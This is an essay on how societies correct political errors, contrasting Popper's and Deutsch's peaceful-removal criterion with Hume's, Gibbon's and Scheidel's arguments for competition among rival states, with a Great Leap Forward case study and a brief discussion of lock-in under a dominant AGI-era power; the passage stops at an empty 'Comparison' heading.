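# Peaceful removal of governments versus rival states as ways of correcting political error

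## What it takes to correct a political error

A political error is a ruler, policy or institution that does serious harm or rests on a false belief, even if no one in power sees it. Theories of how societies correct such errors fall broadly into two groups. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a society corrects itself through institutions that let it remove bad rulers without violence, and the physicist David Deutsch has extended the idea from rulers to policies. An older line of thought, which runs from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume to the historian Walter Scheidel, credits competition among independent states. Most of the argument concerns the past, but it also bears on whether a future single power that was open at home and had no rivals abroad would keep correcting its mistakes.

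Under this definition, a policy can be an error even if the people in charge do not think so. A tax that starves a province is an error from the day the ministry issues it, even if the ministry admits this only later. A change of policy is not necessarily a correction, since a government may replace a tolerable policy with a worse one. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) called dismissal by majority vote the best procedure yet invented, but declined to claim that the majority would usually be right.

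### Errors of fact, of value and of machinery

An error of fact or method is a false belief about current conditions or about what a measure will achieve. For example, a government may think it has grain that it does not have, or expect a price ceiling to end a shortage that the ceiling prolongs. Such errors tend to leave physical evidence that critics can point to, such as an empty granary, although powerful people may still deny them for years.

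An error of value lies in the aim itself. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, according to Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The crusade achieved its aim, as Catharism had gone from Europe by 1350, and the Church could not have learned from that result that it had done wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to suspect that present societies are in the same position. The first is that most other societies have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is as well. The second is that current practices could turn out to be horribly wrong in many separate ways, so even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one is real may be large. For example, if twenty independent practices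 each had a 5 per cent chance of being a grave wrong, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real moral mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so any such figure is rough, but the argument does not depend on an exact one.

Some political errors damage the means by which a society finds and undoes its other errors, such as a ban on opposition newspapers or a law that lets a president postpone elections at will. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, thought the great privilege of the Americans was to make "repairable mistakes". Knowledge Problem's *Repairable Mistakes*, a commentary on Tocqueville, points out that mistakes stay repairable only while the means of repair stay intact, and that a majority can weaken those means legally. People disagree about which institutions are at fault. Popper thought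 proportional representation was, because coalitions make it unclear who is to blame, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that divided government does the same in the two-party United States.

### Five steps, and an inflated harvest

Correcting a political error takes five things. Someone has to notice the error, and others have to be able to hear about it. The ruler or the policy has to be removed, and a better alternative has to be available. Afterward, the society must still be able to do all this again.

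Suppose a state feeds its cities by taking 30 per cent of each district's reported harvest. One district grows 1,000 tonnes of grain and needs 600 to feed itself. If its governor reported this honestly, the state would take 300 tonnes and leave 700. But the governor hopes for promotion and reports 2,000, so the state takes 600 tonnes and leaves 400, two thirds of what the district needs. Other governors also exaggerate, and the ministry concludes from the totals that the country has a glut and moves farm labourers into factories.

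Noticing the hunger is the easy part of correcting this error, since the farmers and the governor see it at once. They may not see the national pattern, because each village can blame its own hunger on theft or weather.

It is harder for the ministry to hear about the shortage. A clerk could write to the ministry, but the letter would pass through the governor's office. A newspaper could print the story if its editor dared. A free grain market would reveal the shortage without requiring anyone to be brave, because the price of bread would rise while the official figures showed abundance. If the market is shut and the editor is too frightened to publish, the ministry has only the governors' reports to go on.

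Something very close to this happened in China during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, which began in 1958. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, describes officials competing to report miraculous yields. The record claim for rice rose from about 24 tonnes a hectare in July 1958 to about 450 by early September. All 22 provinces for which the paper gives figures inflated their output that year, and Shandong reported roughly four times what it had grown. Beijing had no independent check on these reports because it had closed the private grain markets and controlled the press, and local officials staged the inspection tours. Mao had also punished leaders who urged caution. The government cut the area sown with grain from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million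 in 1959, when it also exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain as famine spread. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made the same diagnosis. His *Insurance Against Famine* (1998) estimates that the authorities overestimated the country's grain by 100 million tonnes as the famine neared its peak.

Fan and his co-authors infer what Chinese officials knew about the famine from how they moved grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to return to hungry villages. By 1959 at the latest, provinces with worse famine were returning more, but Beijing did not begin to take less grain from those provinces until 1961. Fan and his co-authors conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not. The inference is fair but not certain, because a central government that knew about the hunger but put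 steel and exports first would have moved grain in much the same way. Either way, the delay was lethal. Over four million people died in 1959 and over ten million in 1960. In 1961, when systematic relief began, deaths fell to about two million, even though the countryside kept less grain per head that year than in any other year since 1958.

Suppose the story finally gets out in the invented state. Removing the minister does not guarantee removing the levy, or vice versa. Voters may throw out the minister, and the successor may keep the levy. Or the minister may stay in office and scrap it. Something like this happened in China, where relief came under the same ruling party that had caused the disaster. A dictatorship can correct a policy, but its subjects have no peaceful way to make it do so.

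The state then needs something to replace the levy. If it only abolishes the levy, the district will have food but the cities will starve. Someone must have thought of an alternative, such as having independent inspectors sample the fields or buying grain at market prices, and there must be some reason to believe it would work. Popper advised changing one institution at a time and watching the effects because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causes are hard to untangle when everything changes at once. The state could try field sampling in two districts before imposing it on forty. It could also look at a neighbouring state that does things differently, if there is one.

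The last requirement is the easiest to forget, because by then the harvest problem is over. An opposition might win the election on the famine, bring in honest crop sampling, and then postpone the next election until "food security" returns. It would have corrected the error about the harvest but made a worse one, because voters could no longer remove it at the scheduled election. Popper took this danger seriously. People have voted for dictatorship before, and most constitutions require more than a bare majority, perhaps two thirds or three quarters, to change their basic rules. Popper himself thought that no majority, however large, should have the right to give up the rule of law that allows it to dismiss a government.

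Correction can fail at different steps. For the inflated harvest, it fails at hearing. For an error of value, it usually fails at noticing, since the people who do notice may be the victims, whom nobody in power regards as competent witnesses. Elizabeth Anderson's *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), which is relevant to both problems, follows the American philosopher John Dewey in treating democracy as a way of pooling information scattered among very different people. This happens through discussion as well as votes, with elections and protests as feedback. On that account, a society that leaves some of its members out loses information that only they could have provided.

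### Correction from within and from outside

A society corrects political errors from within through its own elections, courts, press, opposition and public criticism. The best-known standard for this is Popper's peaceful-removal criterion, which is whether people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Deutsch's version includes bad policies too. Popper said in Der Spiegel (1987) that there are only two forms of state, those that pass the test and those that fail it, whatever they are called. Monarchies such as Denmark and Norway pass, while the German Democratic Republic did not. An open society is one in which people may criticise and peacefully change customs as well as rulers and policies. In the harvest story, correction from within happens through the newspaper, the opposition party and the ballot.

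Correction from outside happens when other independent states provide a comparison, a place to emigrate to, refuge for dissenters, or a threat of defeat. A rival here means an independent state strong enough that another power cannot dictate to it. It need not be hostile; a friendly neighbour with full granaries also counts. In the harvest story, farmers cross the border to eat, the clerk publishes his figures from exile, and a general reports that hungry conscripts would lose a war. None of this requires the state to hold an election, but the farmers and the clerk need another state to go to.

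### Four arrangements

A society may be open or closed, and it may or may not have rivals, which gives four possibilities.

| Arrangement | What can correct its errors | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open, with rivals | Both routes | Britain and the United States today |
| Open, without rivals | Correction from within only | Almost none |
| Closed, with rivals | Correction from outside, or the rulers' own change of mind | Sparta; East Germany; China in 1959 |
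| Closed, without rivals | The rulers' own change of mind, or revolt | No complete case; some large empires came near it in their own regions |

Historical cases do not fit these categories neatly. Sparta had rivals all around it but strictly limited its citizens' contact with foreigners, so a closed state can shut out part of what it might learn from its neighbours. China had powerful rivals in 1959, but this did not save its villagers from famine.

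There are almost no historical examples of an open society without rivals, meaning an open state or coalition that no outside state can resist or escape. The United States perhaps came closest after the Soviet collapse of 1991, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons and Washington could never dictate to China. This is also the case that matters for the future of AI, because a single open country or alliance would be in this position if it gained a decisive lead in the technology. Anyone who wants to know how such a power would behave has to reason from the other three cases: open societies with rivals, and closed societies with or without them.

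Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forethought, a research organisation, expects AGI to speed up technical progress so sharply that even a small lead by one country or coalition could soon become decisive. AGI could also do the work of the officials, police and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed and sometimes failed to get. People who study the subject dispute these forecasts.

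Lock-in is a state of affairs after which the long-run values or institutions of a society are very unlikely to change. In some of the central cases, the people in power could change course whenever they liked but never do. Forethought therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman based on uncertainty, in which many long-run outcomes are realistic possibilities before the event and only a few are afterwards. No sharp line separates lock-in from the ordinary influence of early choices on later ones. On this view, a world government or a truly dominant country would be more prone to lock-in than today's states because it would no longer face pressure to change from outside competitors.

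Lock-in differs from closure, which is the loss of a society's ability to remove its rulers peacefully. Closure can be brief. Athens lost its democracy after Sparta defeated it in 404 BC and regained it the following year. Lock-in could also happen without closure. Once people can choose the values of the AI systems that will make up most of the next generation, and perhaps the values of their own children, they may pass on the moral views of their day. Such a society might hold honest elections for a thousand years, but if its founders had been wrong about something important, probably none of the voters would notice.

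## The case for correction from within: Popper and Deutsch

Popper wrote most of his case for correction from within while teaching in New Zealand before and during the Second World War. He called the work his "war effort" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), yet the first volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is largely an attack on Plato. Popper thought Plato had started political philosophy with the wrong question, and that defenders of democracy were still trying to answer it.

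### Why "Who should rule?" is the wrong question

Plato asked who should rule the state, and answered that the wisest and best should. Later writers kept the question but changed the answer to the general will, the master race, the industrial workers or the people. Popper complained that such answers are too easy to give. Nobody argues for rule by the greatest fool, so a philosopher who recommends rule by the best has told us almost nothing. Even Plato's admirers grant that real rulers are often neither good nor wise. Popper thought they had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it was sensible to prepare for bad ones from the start.

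The question also assumes that some person or class holds practically unlimited power, so the only thing left to decide is who should hold it. Popper called this assumption the theory of unchecked sovereignty. He replied that no ruler has ever had such power. Even the worst tyrant depends on secret police and hangmen, and has to play one group off against another to keep them loyal. Popper added that this is true only as long as one man cannot gather enough physical force to dominate everybody else.

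A ruler can depend on supporters without being accountable to them. *Was Karl Popper a Civic Republican?* (Buráň, 2025) quotes Popper's explanation of the difference. A tyrant may bribe one section of the population, but that section has no institution through which to claim the money as a right, so he can drop it and buy support elsewhere. Once we admit that power always has some limits, we can ask how to build better ones, and "Who should rule?" never leads us to that question.

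### A people that votes for a tyrant

Suppose 60 per cent of voters elect a man who has promised to abolish elections, and he keeps his promise. A democrat who believes that the majority should always rule must then both obey him, because the majority chose him, and oppose him, because the majority no longer rules. Popper said that such votes had left believers in majority rule in a hopeless intellectual position. In a note that appears online as *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy*, he credits the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with first seeing that Plato's criticism of democracy contained this puzzle. *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) describes the puzzle as less well known than Popper's paradoxes of freedom and tolerance.

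Popper thought every other answer to "Who should rule?" had the same problem. The wisest man may decide that the best man should rule instead, and the best man may then hand power to the majority. Making the law supreme does not solve this, because the law can require everyone to obey one man, as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus noticed.

A believer in majority rule can reply that the principle covers future majorities too, so today's voters may do anything except stop later ones from deciding. This removes the contradiction, but it puts the survival of the procedure above what any particular majority wants, which is very close to Popper's position.

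### Getting rid of bad rulers

Popper posed his replacement question in two versions. In 1945 he asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. In his 1988 article for The Economist, he asked how to remove rulers without bloodshed. An institution can do one without the other. A court that strikes down a decree limits the damage but leaves the ruler in place, while an election may remove a ruler whose power nothing limited during his four years in office. Popper wanted both, but the version about removal became the famous one.

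Popper's definition of democracy in *The Open Society* requires institutions that let the ruled dismiss their rulers, and social traditions that make it hard for those in power to destroy these institutions. People tend to leave out the second condition. A country that has just held its first free election has met the first but may be far from meeting the second.

This argument does not require majorities to be right. Buráň quotes Popper's example of a majority, all under six feet tall, who vote to make everyone taller pay all the taxes. Popper accepted that a benevolent tyrant might adopt better policies than a democracy, but he still preferred a bad policy in a democracy, so long as its opponents were free to work for peaceful change. The losing side accepts the result to keep the institutions working, but it need not think the result correct and can start campaigning against it the next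 day.

Even if majorities are often wrong, their verdicts can help correct errors, partly because of the incentive they give governments. Popper wrote in *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987) that a government has a strong reason to keep voters content if they can throw it out, and loses that reason once it knows they cannot. He also thought that judging a policy was much easier than designing one, and liked to quote the Athenian statesman Pericles on this point. People who have lived under a government have felt what it did. A farmer, for example, can know that his children are hungry without knowing how to run a grain ministry.

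Popper also argued, in 1945, that a benevolent dictator would struggle to learn whether his measures were doing any good, since people under authoritarian rule do not dare to complain. His argument fits the case of China well, where officials reported exaggerated harvests to Beijing more than a decade later.

Fear of dismissal does not always push a government to correct errors of value. A government that wants to stay in office will try to keep voters content, but voters may be content with a policy that does terrible things to a minority or to foreigners. In that case the threat of an election gives the government no reason to stop. People in an open society are still free to tell the majority that it is wrong, though this can take a long time to work.

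### Election day as a day of judgment

Popper's main practical example concerned voting systems. Under proportional representation, parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Under plurality voting, which Britain uses for its parliament and the United States for most elections to Congress, each district elects the candidate with the most votes. Popper thought the usual case for proportional representation depended on the old question of who should rule. The argument is that the people are the rightful rulers and govern through their representatives, so parliament should mirror them as exactly as possible. *Who Should Decide?* (2010), a blog post on Popper's political thought, makes the same complaint about people who want voting systems to be "fair". Without the premise that the people are the rightful rulers, we can compare voting systems by how well they let people dismiss a government.

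Popper worried that a small party could decide who governs, as in this example with invented numbers. A party governs alone on 52 per cent of the vote and the seats. It governs badly and falls to 44 per cent at the next election, while the main opposition wins 42 and a small party wins 14. Most voters have now voted for other parties, but the prime minister can stay in office by making a deal with the small party. Two years later the small party may change sides and install the opposition without an election.

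Popper thought that when blame is spread across a coalition, voters come to treat a loss of 5 or 10 per cent as a passing dip in popularity. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", on which a government answers for its record and the opposition explains what it should have done. He also disliked proportional representation because members of parliament who owe their seats to a party list have a duty to the party. By contrast, Winston Churchill, whom Popper admired, changed parties twice.

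The argument is strongest on what happens after an election defeat. With two main parties, the loser has to ask what it got wrong, and after two or three defeats in a row its search for new ideas may become frantic. Popper thought this was healthy. It links removing rulers to correcting ideas, because a party that wants to win again has a reason to drop the policies that lost it the election. This only works if the opposition is good enough, since voters will keep a bad government if they expect the alternative to be no better.

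Popper supported these claims with reasoning and general observation, and gave no figures. Countries with proportional representation also meet his criterion, so it does not settle which voting system is better. He counted a vote in an elected parliament as a peaceful way to bring down a government, and West Germany's parliament did this in 1982, when the small Free Democratic Party switched sides and Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt as chancellor. Popper's objection is that voters have too little control over the removal. Plurality voting can fail in the same way. In Britain's 2005 election, Labour kept its majority in the House of Commons, and so stayed in government, with about 35 per cent of the vote. Popper admitted that Britain and the United States were not immune to such outcomes, and he did not advise every democracy to give up proportional representation. Only studies of actual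 elections can show whether clearer responsibility leads to better correction.

### Reforms that a successor can undo

Dismissing a government achieves little if its successor cannot reverse what it did. In his advice on reform, Popper therefore also assumed that governments would make mistakes. In *The Open Society* he contrasted Utopian engineering, which works from a blueprint for a whole society, with piecemeal engineering, which starts from an urgent evil and makes one change at a time. His examples, fairly ambitious for 1945, included unemployment insurance, health insurance and government budgets designed to counter a depression.

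Popper had several reasons for preferring the piecemeal method. People find it easier to agree that somebody is suffering than to agree on what an ideal society would look like. If a change to a single institution goes wrong, the damage is limited and readjustment is not very difficult. Rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint takes longer than one planner's lifetime and hurts many people along the way, so the planners have to ignore many complaints. Some of those complaints will be unreasonable, but planners who silence them will also silence reasonable ones. By the time the plan is half finished, a new generation may want a different ideal, in which case the sacrifices will have been for nothing.

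Popper argued that a new tax or penal law is an experiment that takes place under normal social conditions, without remaking everything else. He agreed with defenders of large plans that socialism in one village, surrounded by a market economy, does not show how socialism works, but he rejected their conclusion that small experiments prove very little. He made a similar point about engineers, who can design an entire factory in advance only because they and others have already made many mistakes with smaller machines.

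It can be hard to tell whether a reform is piecemeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper, when he was writing these books, regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The full facts were not yet widely known, and he later firmly opposed Soviet communism, but if the inventor of the distinction could misapply it so badly, other people will too. It might be better to ask whether the next government could undo the reform without too much harm. To answer that, Popper would not have had to decide how large a "small" reform can be.

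### Deutsch adds policies

Deutsch adopts most of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Thousand Nations' *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011), a post on a blog that favours competition among governments, quotes the central passage at length. In it Deutsch raises a more serious objection to the question "Who should rule?", that it encourages violence on both sides. Rulers who think the right people are in power will treat opposition to themselves as opposition to what is right. Opponents who think the policies are bad will conclude that the wrong people are in power and that using force to remove them is justified. Deutsch argues that people could not avoid this by agreeing on who should rule, because they would first have to agree on what is right, and if they did, the rulers would have nothing to do.

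Deutsch's own standard is that a political system should make it as easy as possible to detect that a leader or policy is bad, to persuade others of this, and to remove the leader or policy without violence. Popper also described democracy as a framework for reforming institutions peacefully, and he tolerated bad policies only if people were free to change them. But his short statements of the test mention only rulers. A country that changes its government every four years but never changes a ruinous farm subsidy passes Popper's test as he usually worded it, and does poorly on Deutsch's. Deutsch's test is also a matter of degree, since "as easy as possible" always leaves room for improvement.

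The idea comes from Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that scientists guess and then try to show that their guesses are wrong, rather than deriving true theories from observations. Deutsch thinks the search for the right ruler repeats the mistake of expecting observations to supply true theories, because in both cases people are looking for a source they can trust. He would judge a constitution by how well it removes bad leaders and policies, and would not expect it to pick good ones in advance. Correcting such errors takes both good institutions and a tradition, among the people who use them, of peacefully criticising everything, including the institutions.

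The comparison with science is useful, but policies are much harder to test than scientific theories. Physicists can work with two theories at once and test both in many places. A country usually has one national tax code at a time, and if the economy slumps, nobody can rerun the year with a different one. People whose income depends on a policy will also dispute the evidence against it. An election is therefore a very noisy test of a government's policies, even when it is clear who was responsible for them.

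Deutsch adds his own argument for plurality voting, which begins with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow showed that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Deutsch concludes that "the will of the people" was never clear enough for any voting system to represent fairly, so proportional representation's claim to fairness should not decide which system to use. He then compares what happens under each system when a policy fails. Under proportional representation, coalition partners tend to adopt compromises that none of them believed in. When a compromise fails, each partner can say that its own policy would have worked, and nobody has to change their mind. Under plurality voting, one party can usually carry out the policy it argued for, so if the policy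 fails, everyone can see whose idea it was.

This improves on Popper's argument because it explains how a voting system could affect what people learn, but it is not decisive. Arrow's theorem also applies to plurality voting, so it removes an argument for proportional representation without providing one for plurality. Large parties are also coalitions of a kind, and their manifestos contain many compromises that no faction fully believed in.

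### Static and dynamic societies

Most societies in history changed very little in a lifetime. Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice, and dynamic if its members keep changing it by criticising old ideas and creating new ones. People in static societies had problems and could think of improvements, but Deutsch thinks their customs kept them from criticising the customs themselves. Children learned to obey before they learned to ask why, and adults who tried something new were shamed or punished.

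Deutsch borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "memes" for ideas that people copy from one another. Some memes last because people examine them and find them true or useful, and others because they suppress people's habit of examining them. The second kind dominates in a static society. Deutsch thinks the West has been changing from a static society to a dynamic one since the Enlightenment, and that the change is incomplete.

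The distinction helps us classify a society that holds honest elections for a thousand years and never questions its founders' values. On Deutsch's account it would be static, at least in its morals, and its elections could not change that, because voters can reject a custom only if they can imagine living without it. The argument would be circular if we called a society static because it did not change, and then explained its lack of change by customs that must have suppressed criticism. The theory needs independent evidence of the suppression, such as laws against innovation or, as in Sparta, against contact with foreigners. Without such evidence, poverty or a small population might explain the slow change just as well.

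### Does the United States pass?

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether the American president should have more power. Patel gave the example of a border wall that a recent president had wanted. The president had a theory that a wall would do good, but Congress opposed it, so nobody could test the theory and then judge him on the result.

Deutsch agreed that this was a big defect in the American system, but did not think one change of that kind would fix it. He said that no country fully meets Popper's criterion. In his telling, the American founders thought they were defending the British constitution against a king who had violated it. Without him, they needed another head of state, and an elected president had a claim to shape legislation that the British king had by then lost. They added checks and balances to stop the president from seizing power.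 Deutsch admires the ingenuity of this, but thinks that as a result nobody is ever to blame for anything.

He called the British system the best in the world, though "far from optimal", because it concentrates blame on the government of the day. Its weakness showed after the Brexit referendum of 2016, when the prime minister, Parliament and the courts all blamed one another until an election produced a majority government. British prime ministers can also fall between elections. Liz Truss left office in 2022 after 49 days, by which time her own chancellor had reversed most of her tax cuts. Peaceful correction of a ruler and a policy can hardly be much faster, although the reaction of the bond markets had already exposed much of the error.

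Deutsch's complaint reveals a tension in Popper's recommendation to balance the rulers' powers against other powers. Strong checks limit the damage a bad president can do, as Popper wanted in 1945, but they also blur responsibility, so voters have a harder time knowing whom to remove. Buráň argues that Popper's model for checks and balances was post-1688 Britain rather than the American separation of powers. That may be right about Popper, but the trade-off remains. A country that fears a single catastrophic ruler has reason to accept some confusion about who is responsible, while one that mostly suffers from ordinary bad policy might do better with the British arrangement.

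### Officials whom nobody elected

Voters can dismiss ministers, but officials make most of the day-to-day decisions and keep their jobs after an election. Popper conceded in The Economist that it was difficult, if not impossible, to hold civil servants to account, and in Der Spiegel he hesitated to call Sweden a good democracy because of what he saw as the dictatorial powers of its tax bureaucracy. Neither article offers a remedy, but *The Open Society* offers a partial one, as Buráň explains. Popper preferred laws that set general rules to laws that give officials discretion, because citizens can debate and amend a rule, while discretionary power tends to grow. General rules still leave officials some discretion, such as deciding which farm to inspect.

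Popper believed that any citizen might have a good criticism of a policy. In *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* (2023), Jeremy Shearmur, Popper's former assistant, asks which institution would carry that criticism to the people in charge. Elections and social media mostly show them how people feel. Citizens may also be unable to follow the expert knowledge behind a policy. Shearmur thinks an open society needs some critical deference to experts, though he admits Popper would not have welcomed the idea. If officials make a technical error that only other officials understand, voters may not notice it, and an election will not help correct it.

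### Elected parties that would abolish elections

An essay in Project Syndicate describes a case in which voters replace a government that believes in democracy with one that does not. The first removal goes smoothly, but there is never a second. Such a government is wrong under Popper's principle that no majority may abolish the rule of law, but the principle does not stop it.

Popper's practical answer was that a tolerant society may suppress intolerant movements, by force if necessary, when they refuse to argue and teach their followers to use fists or pistols. He thought suppression most unwise as long as argument and public opinion could contain them. West Germany adopted a legal version of this after the war. Its constitution protects certain democratic principles from amendment, and its constitutional court can ban parties that set out to destroy them. A government that could ban its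 opponents as intolerant could use that power to avoid dismissal, which is one reason to leave the decision to a court.

Popper did not claim to have solved this, and wrote that "No infallible means exist". This leaves a weakness in his criterion, because a country fails the test only once it has lost the peaceful remedy. Any earlier warning would have to come from the second half of his definition, the traditions that make it hard for rulers to destroy the institutions, and these are much harder to observe than an election. Buráň quotes Popper as saying that democracy may help to preserve freedom but cannot create it if citizens do not care for it.

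### Bad policies that survive elections

A Thousand Nations quotes Deutsch with approval but adds an objection. The blogger writes that democracy is very good at removing bad leaders but terrible at removing bad policies, and that the power to leave a country, combined with free discussion, works better. The post gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because each voter judges hundreds of policies with a single vote. Suppose both main parties support the grain levy from the harvest story. Voters can throw out one party after another, and each defeated party can search for new ideas, but neither has a reason to reconsider the levy, because no party has lost an election over it.

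Deutsch could reply that this is a fault in existing democracies and that his standard correctly identifies it. That seems fair, but it makes the case for removing bad policies weaker than the case for removing bad rulers. Popper could point to the majority vote, which removes a government on a known date. For policies, Deutsch relies on criticism to persuade enough people, and nothing guarantees that it will do so by any particular time.

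Samuel Kuypers (2026), in *The Cost of Bad Rulers*, argues that violence is only one of the costs of replacing a bad ruler. The process can also be slow, wasteful or badly informed, so he thinks a good political system should minimise the total cost. He applies this to anyone who makes decisions for others. Voters who want to replace the head of a nationalised industry must first learn a good deal about how it works, for very little personal benefit. In a competitive private industry, a board with detailed knowledge can dismiss the chief executive, and customers can buy from someone else. Children can hardly replace their parents, and Kuypers takes this as a reason for parents to use their authority with great restraint.

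The proposal leads him to decentralisation. Swiss cantons set many of their own taxes and compete for residents and firms, and he says the Dutch provinces did something similar in the seventeenth century. Of two democracies that pass Popper's test, the one with more local competition may correct its mistakes more easily.

Counting the difficulty of removing rulers is an improvement, because a right of removal that takes ten years to use is not worth much. Minimising that difficulty is more doubtful. No constitution can make it easy to remove only the bad rulers, since people disagree about which ones are bad, and a rule that lets voters dismiss an incompetent minister in a week also lets them dismiss a competent one in the middle of an unpopular but necessary reform. Kuypers also treats leaving as a form of replacement. A firm that moves to another canton escapes a bad tax, but the people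 who set the tax are still in office, and the residents who could not afford to move still pay it. The firm's departure corrects the error only if the loss persuades the canton to change.

### One state at a time

Swiss cantons compete under a common federal government, so Kuypers's kind of competition does not require independent rival states. A very large state could in principle have thousands of competing local governments and no foreign neighbours.

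Popper's criterion would allow this too. Two countries with the same constitution and political traditions would both pass if their citizens could remove the government peacefully, even if one had forty neighbours and the other covered the whole Earth. When Popper discussed other states in these chapters of *The Open Society*, he was mainly concerned with aggression. He wanted regional and worldwide protective institutions to prevent what he called international crime, and he did not think this was a very difficult problem. He did not say there that a country needs neighbours to find its own mistakes.

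His argument does depend on people having something to compare their government with. Voters need some idea of what a better government could have done, and a defeated party needs a source of new ideas. Popper and Deutsch both believed that people can invent alternatives by thinking and arguing. Elsewhere, Popper also gave much of the credit to culture clash, the contact with foreigners that shows people their own customs are not the only possible ones. A country can meet the criterion whether its alternatives all come from home or all come from abroad.

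## The case for correction from outside: competition among independent states

A ruler who has shut the newspapers and cancelled elections has escaped every peaceful remedy that Popper and Deutsch describe. A line of writers beginning with Hume thought that neighbouring states could restrain such a ruler when his own people could not. Most of these writers wanted to explain why learning or wealth had grown in Europe, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to political error.

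### Hume on small states and jealous neighbours

In "Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences" (1742; reprinted in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, 1987), Hume claims that nothing helps learning more than having many independent states close together, linked by trade and diplomacy. He thought it obvious that such states try to outdo one another, and wrote more about how small territories limit the power of rulers and the authority of famous thinkers.

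His argument about power is that a large state can oppress its people one part at a time. Most people live too far away to notice, and those in each discontented province are afraid to rebel because they do not know what the others will do. Distance also makes subjects revere the king, since few see him closely enough to know his weaknesses. In a small state everyone hears of an injustice at once. This is a good argument, but it depends on the size of a state and not on its neighbours, so it would apply equally to a small republic alone on an island.

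Neighbours matter much more to his argument about authority. Within one country, people may accept a doctrine because a great man taught it or because everyone they know believes it. Across a border, "mutual jealousy" makes people reluctant to accept foreigners' opinions without checking them. Hume's example was the philosophy of René Descartes, which the French had adopted eagerly in the late seventeenth century and whose weak points other nations soon found. He added that Newton's theory had faced its most severe tests abroad. On this account, the check works even if everyone is prejudiced, as long as prejudices differ from place to place, because a doctrine supported only by prejudice will then fail somewhere.

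Neighbouring states need not be enemies. In *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, Hume argued that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them.

Hume thought that seas, rivers and mountains had divided Europe into many governments, making it a large copy of ancient Greece with its many little republics. He contrasted Europe with China, a single empire with one language and one law, so that the authority of Confucius spread easily throughout it and later generations did not dare to dispute him. Hume could have strengthened his case by adding that Confucius lived when China consisted of many competing states.

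Hume's footnote to this passage gives evidence against his thesis. He asks how the Chinese could be so prosperous and well governed under a monarch, and answers that they had no strong neighbours. The emperors had therefore neglected the army, which was little more than a bad militia and could not have put down a general rising. Fear of rebellion obliged them to keep their governors under general laws. In this case the absence of rivals restrained the rulers, because it left them without the soldiers they needed to ignore their people. Hume even thought such a monarchy might be the best of all governments, if it could defend itself.

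### From Gibbon to Scheidel

Edward Gibbon applied the argument to politics in the first volume of his history of the Roman Empire (1776). In a passage reproduced in History Moments (2021), he imagines a modern European tyrant whom nobody at home resists. The example of other kings, the fear of censure, the advice of allies and the dread of enemies would still restrain him, and his victim could escape across a border and start again. A Roman emperor's victim had nowhere to go, because the empire "filled the world" and had become "a safe and dreary prison". Elsewhere, Gibbon pointed out that a continent with many rulers is more likely to have a talented one.

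James Dunbar, a philosopher at Aberdeen, wrote in his 1780 essay *Of the Farther Tendency of Local Circumstances to Affect the Proceedings of Nations* that the monarch of a great empire can defy both the complaints of his people and "the revolt of provinces". He argued that the rivalry that drives independent states dies out once they belong to one system. He admitted that China had enjoyed long public happiness under such a system, but thought its sciences had barely advanced for ages.

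Modern historians turned these remarks into an explanation of why sustained economic growth began in Europe. E. L. Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), called the arrangement the "states system". FEE's *Europe Rose Because of Jurisdictional Competition* (2017), a piece of free-market advocacy, quotes his view that rulers of fairly small states learned to attract and keep the best taxpayers by supplying order and courts. The economic historian Joel Mokyr was not convinced that competition for taxpayers mattered most. In a preliminary paper, *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), he points out that Britain was among the most successful economies and also the most heavily taxed. He thinks fragmentation mattered because Europe's rulers could not coordinate to suppress new ideas.

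Mokyr does not think fragmentation was enough. In a column for VoxEU, he notes that India and the Middle East were also fragmented for much of their history without the same result. Europe combined many governments with a single market for ideas, in which scholars wrote in Latin for readers across the continent.

Walter Scheidel takes the argument furthest in *Escape from Rome* (2020), where he traces every other proposed cause of modernity, from overseas trade to a culture of knowledge, back to the fact that no empire replaced Rome in Europe. He includes divisions of power within states as well as between them. Extracts in Labaree's commentary on the book describe kings, lords, bishops and merchants who each held a different kind of power and had to bargain. Scheidel openly acknowledges the violence that came with a divided Europe, and a review for the Cato Institute cites his figure of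 443 wars there between 1500 and 1800.

Historians still dispute how much of Europe's growth this explains. Even if Scheidel is right, growth is a poor measure of political correction, since several of the states that grew richest in this period also ran slave colonies. It is more useful to ask how a neighbour could help a society correct an error. There are at least four ways, and each depends on different conditions.

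### Comparison

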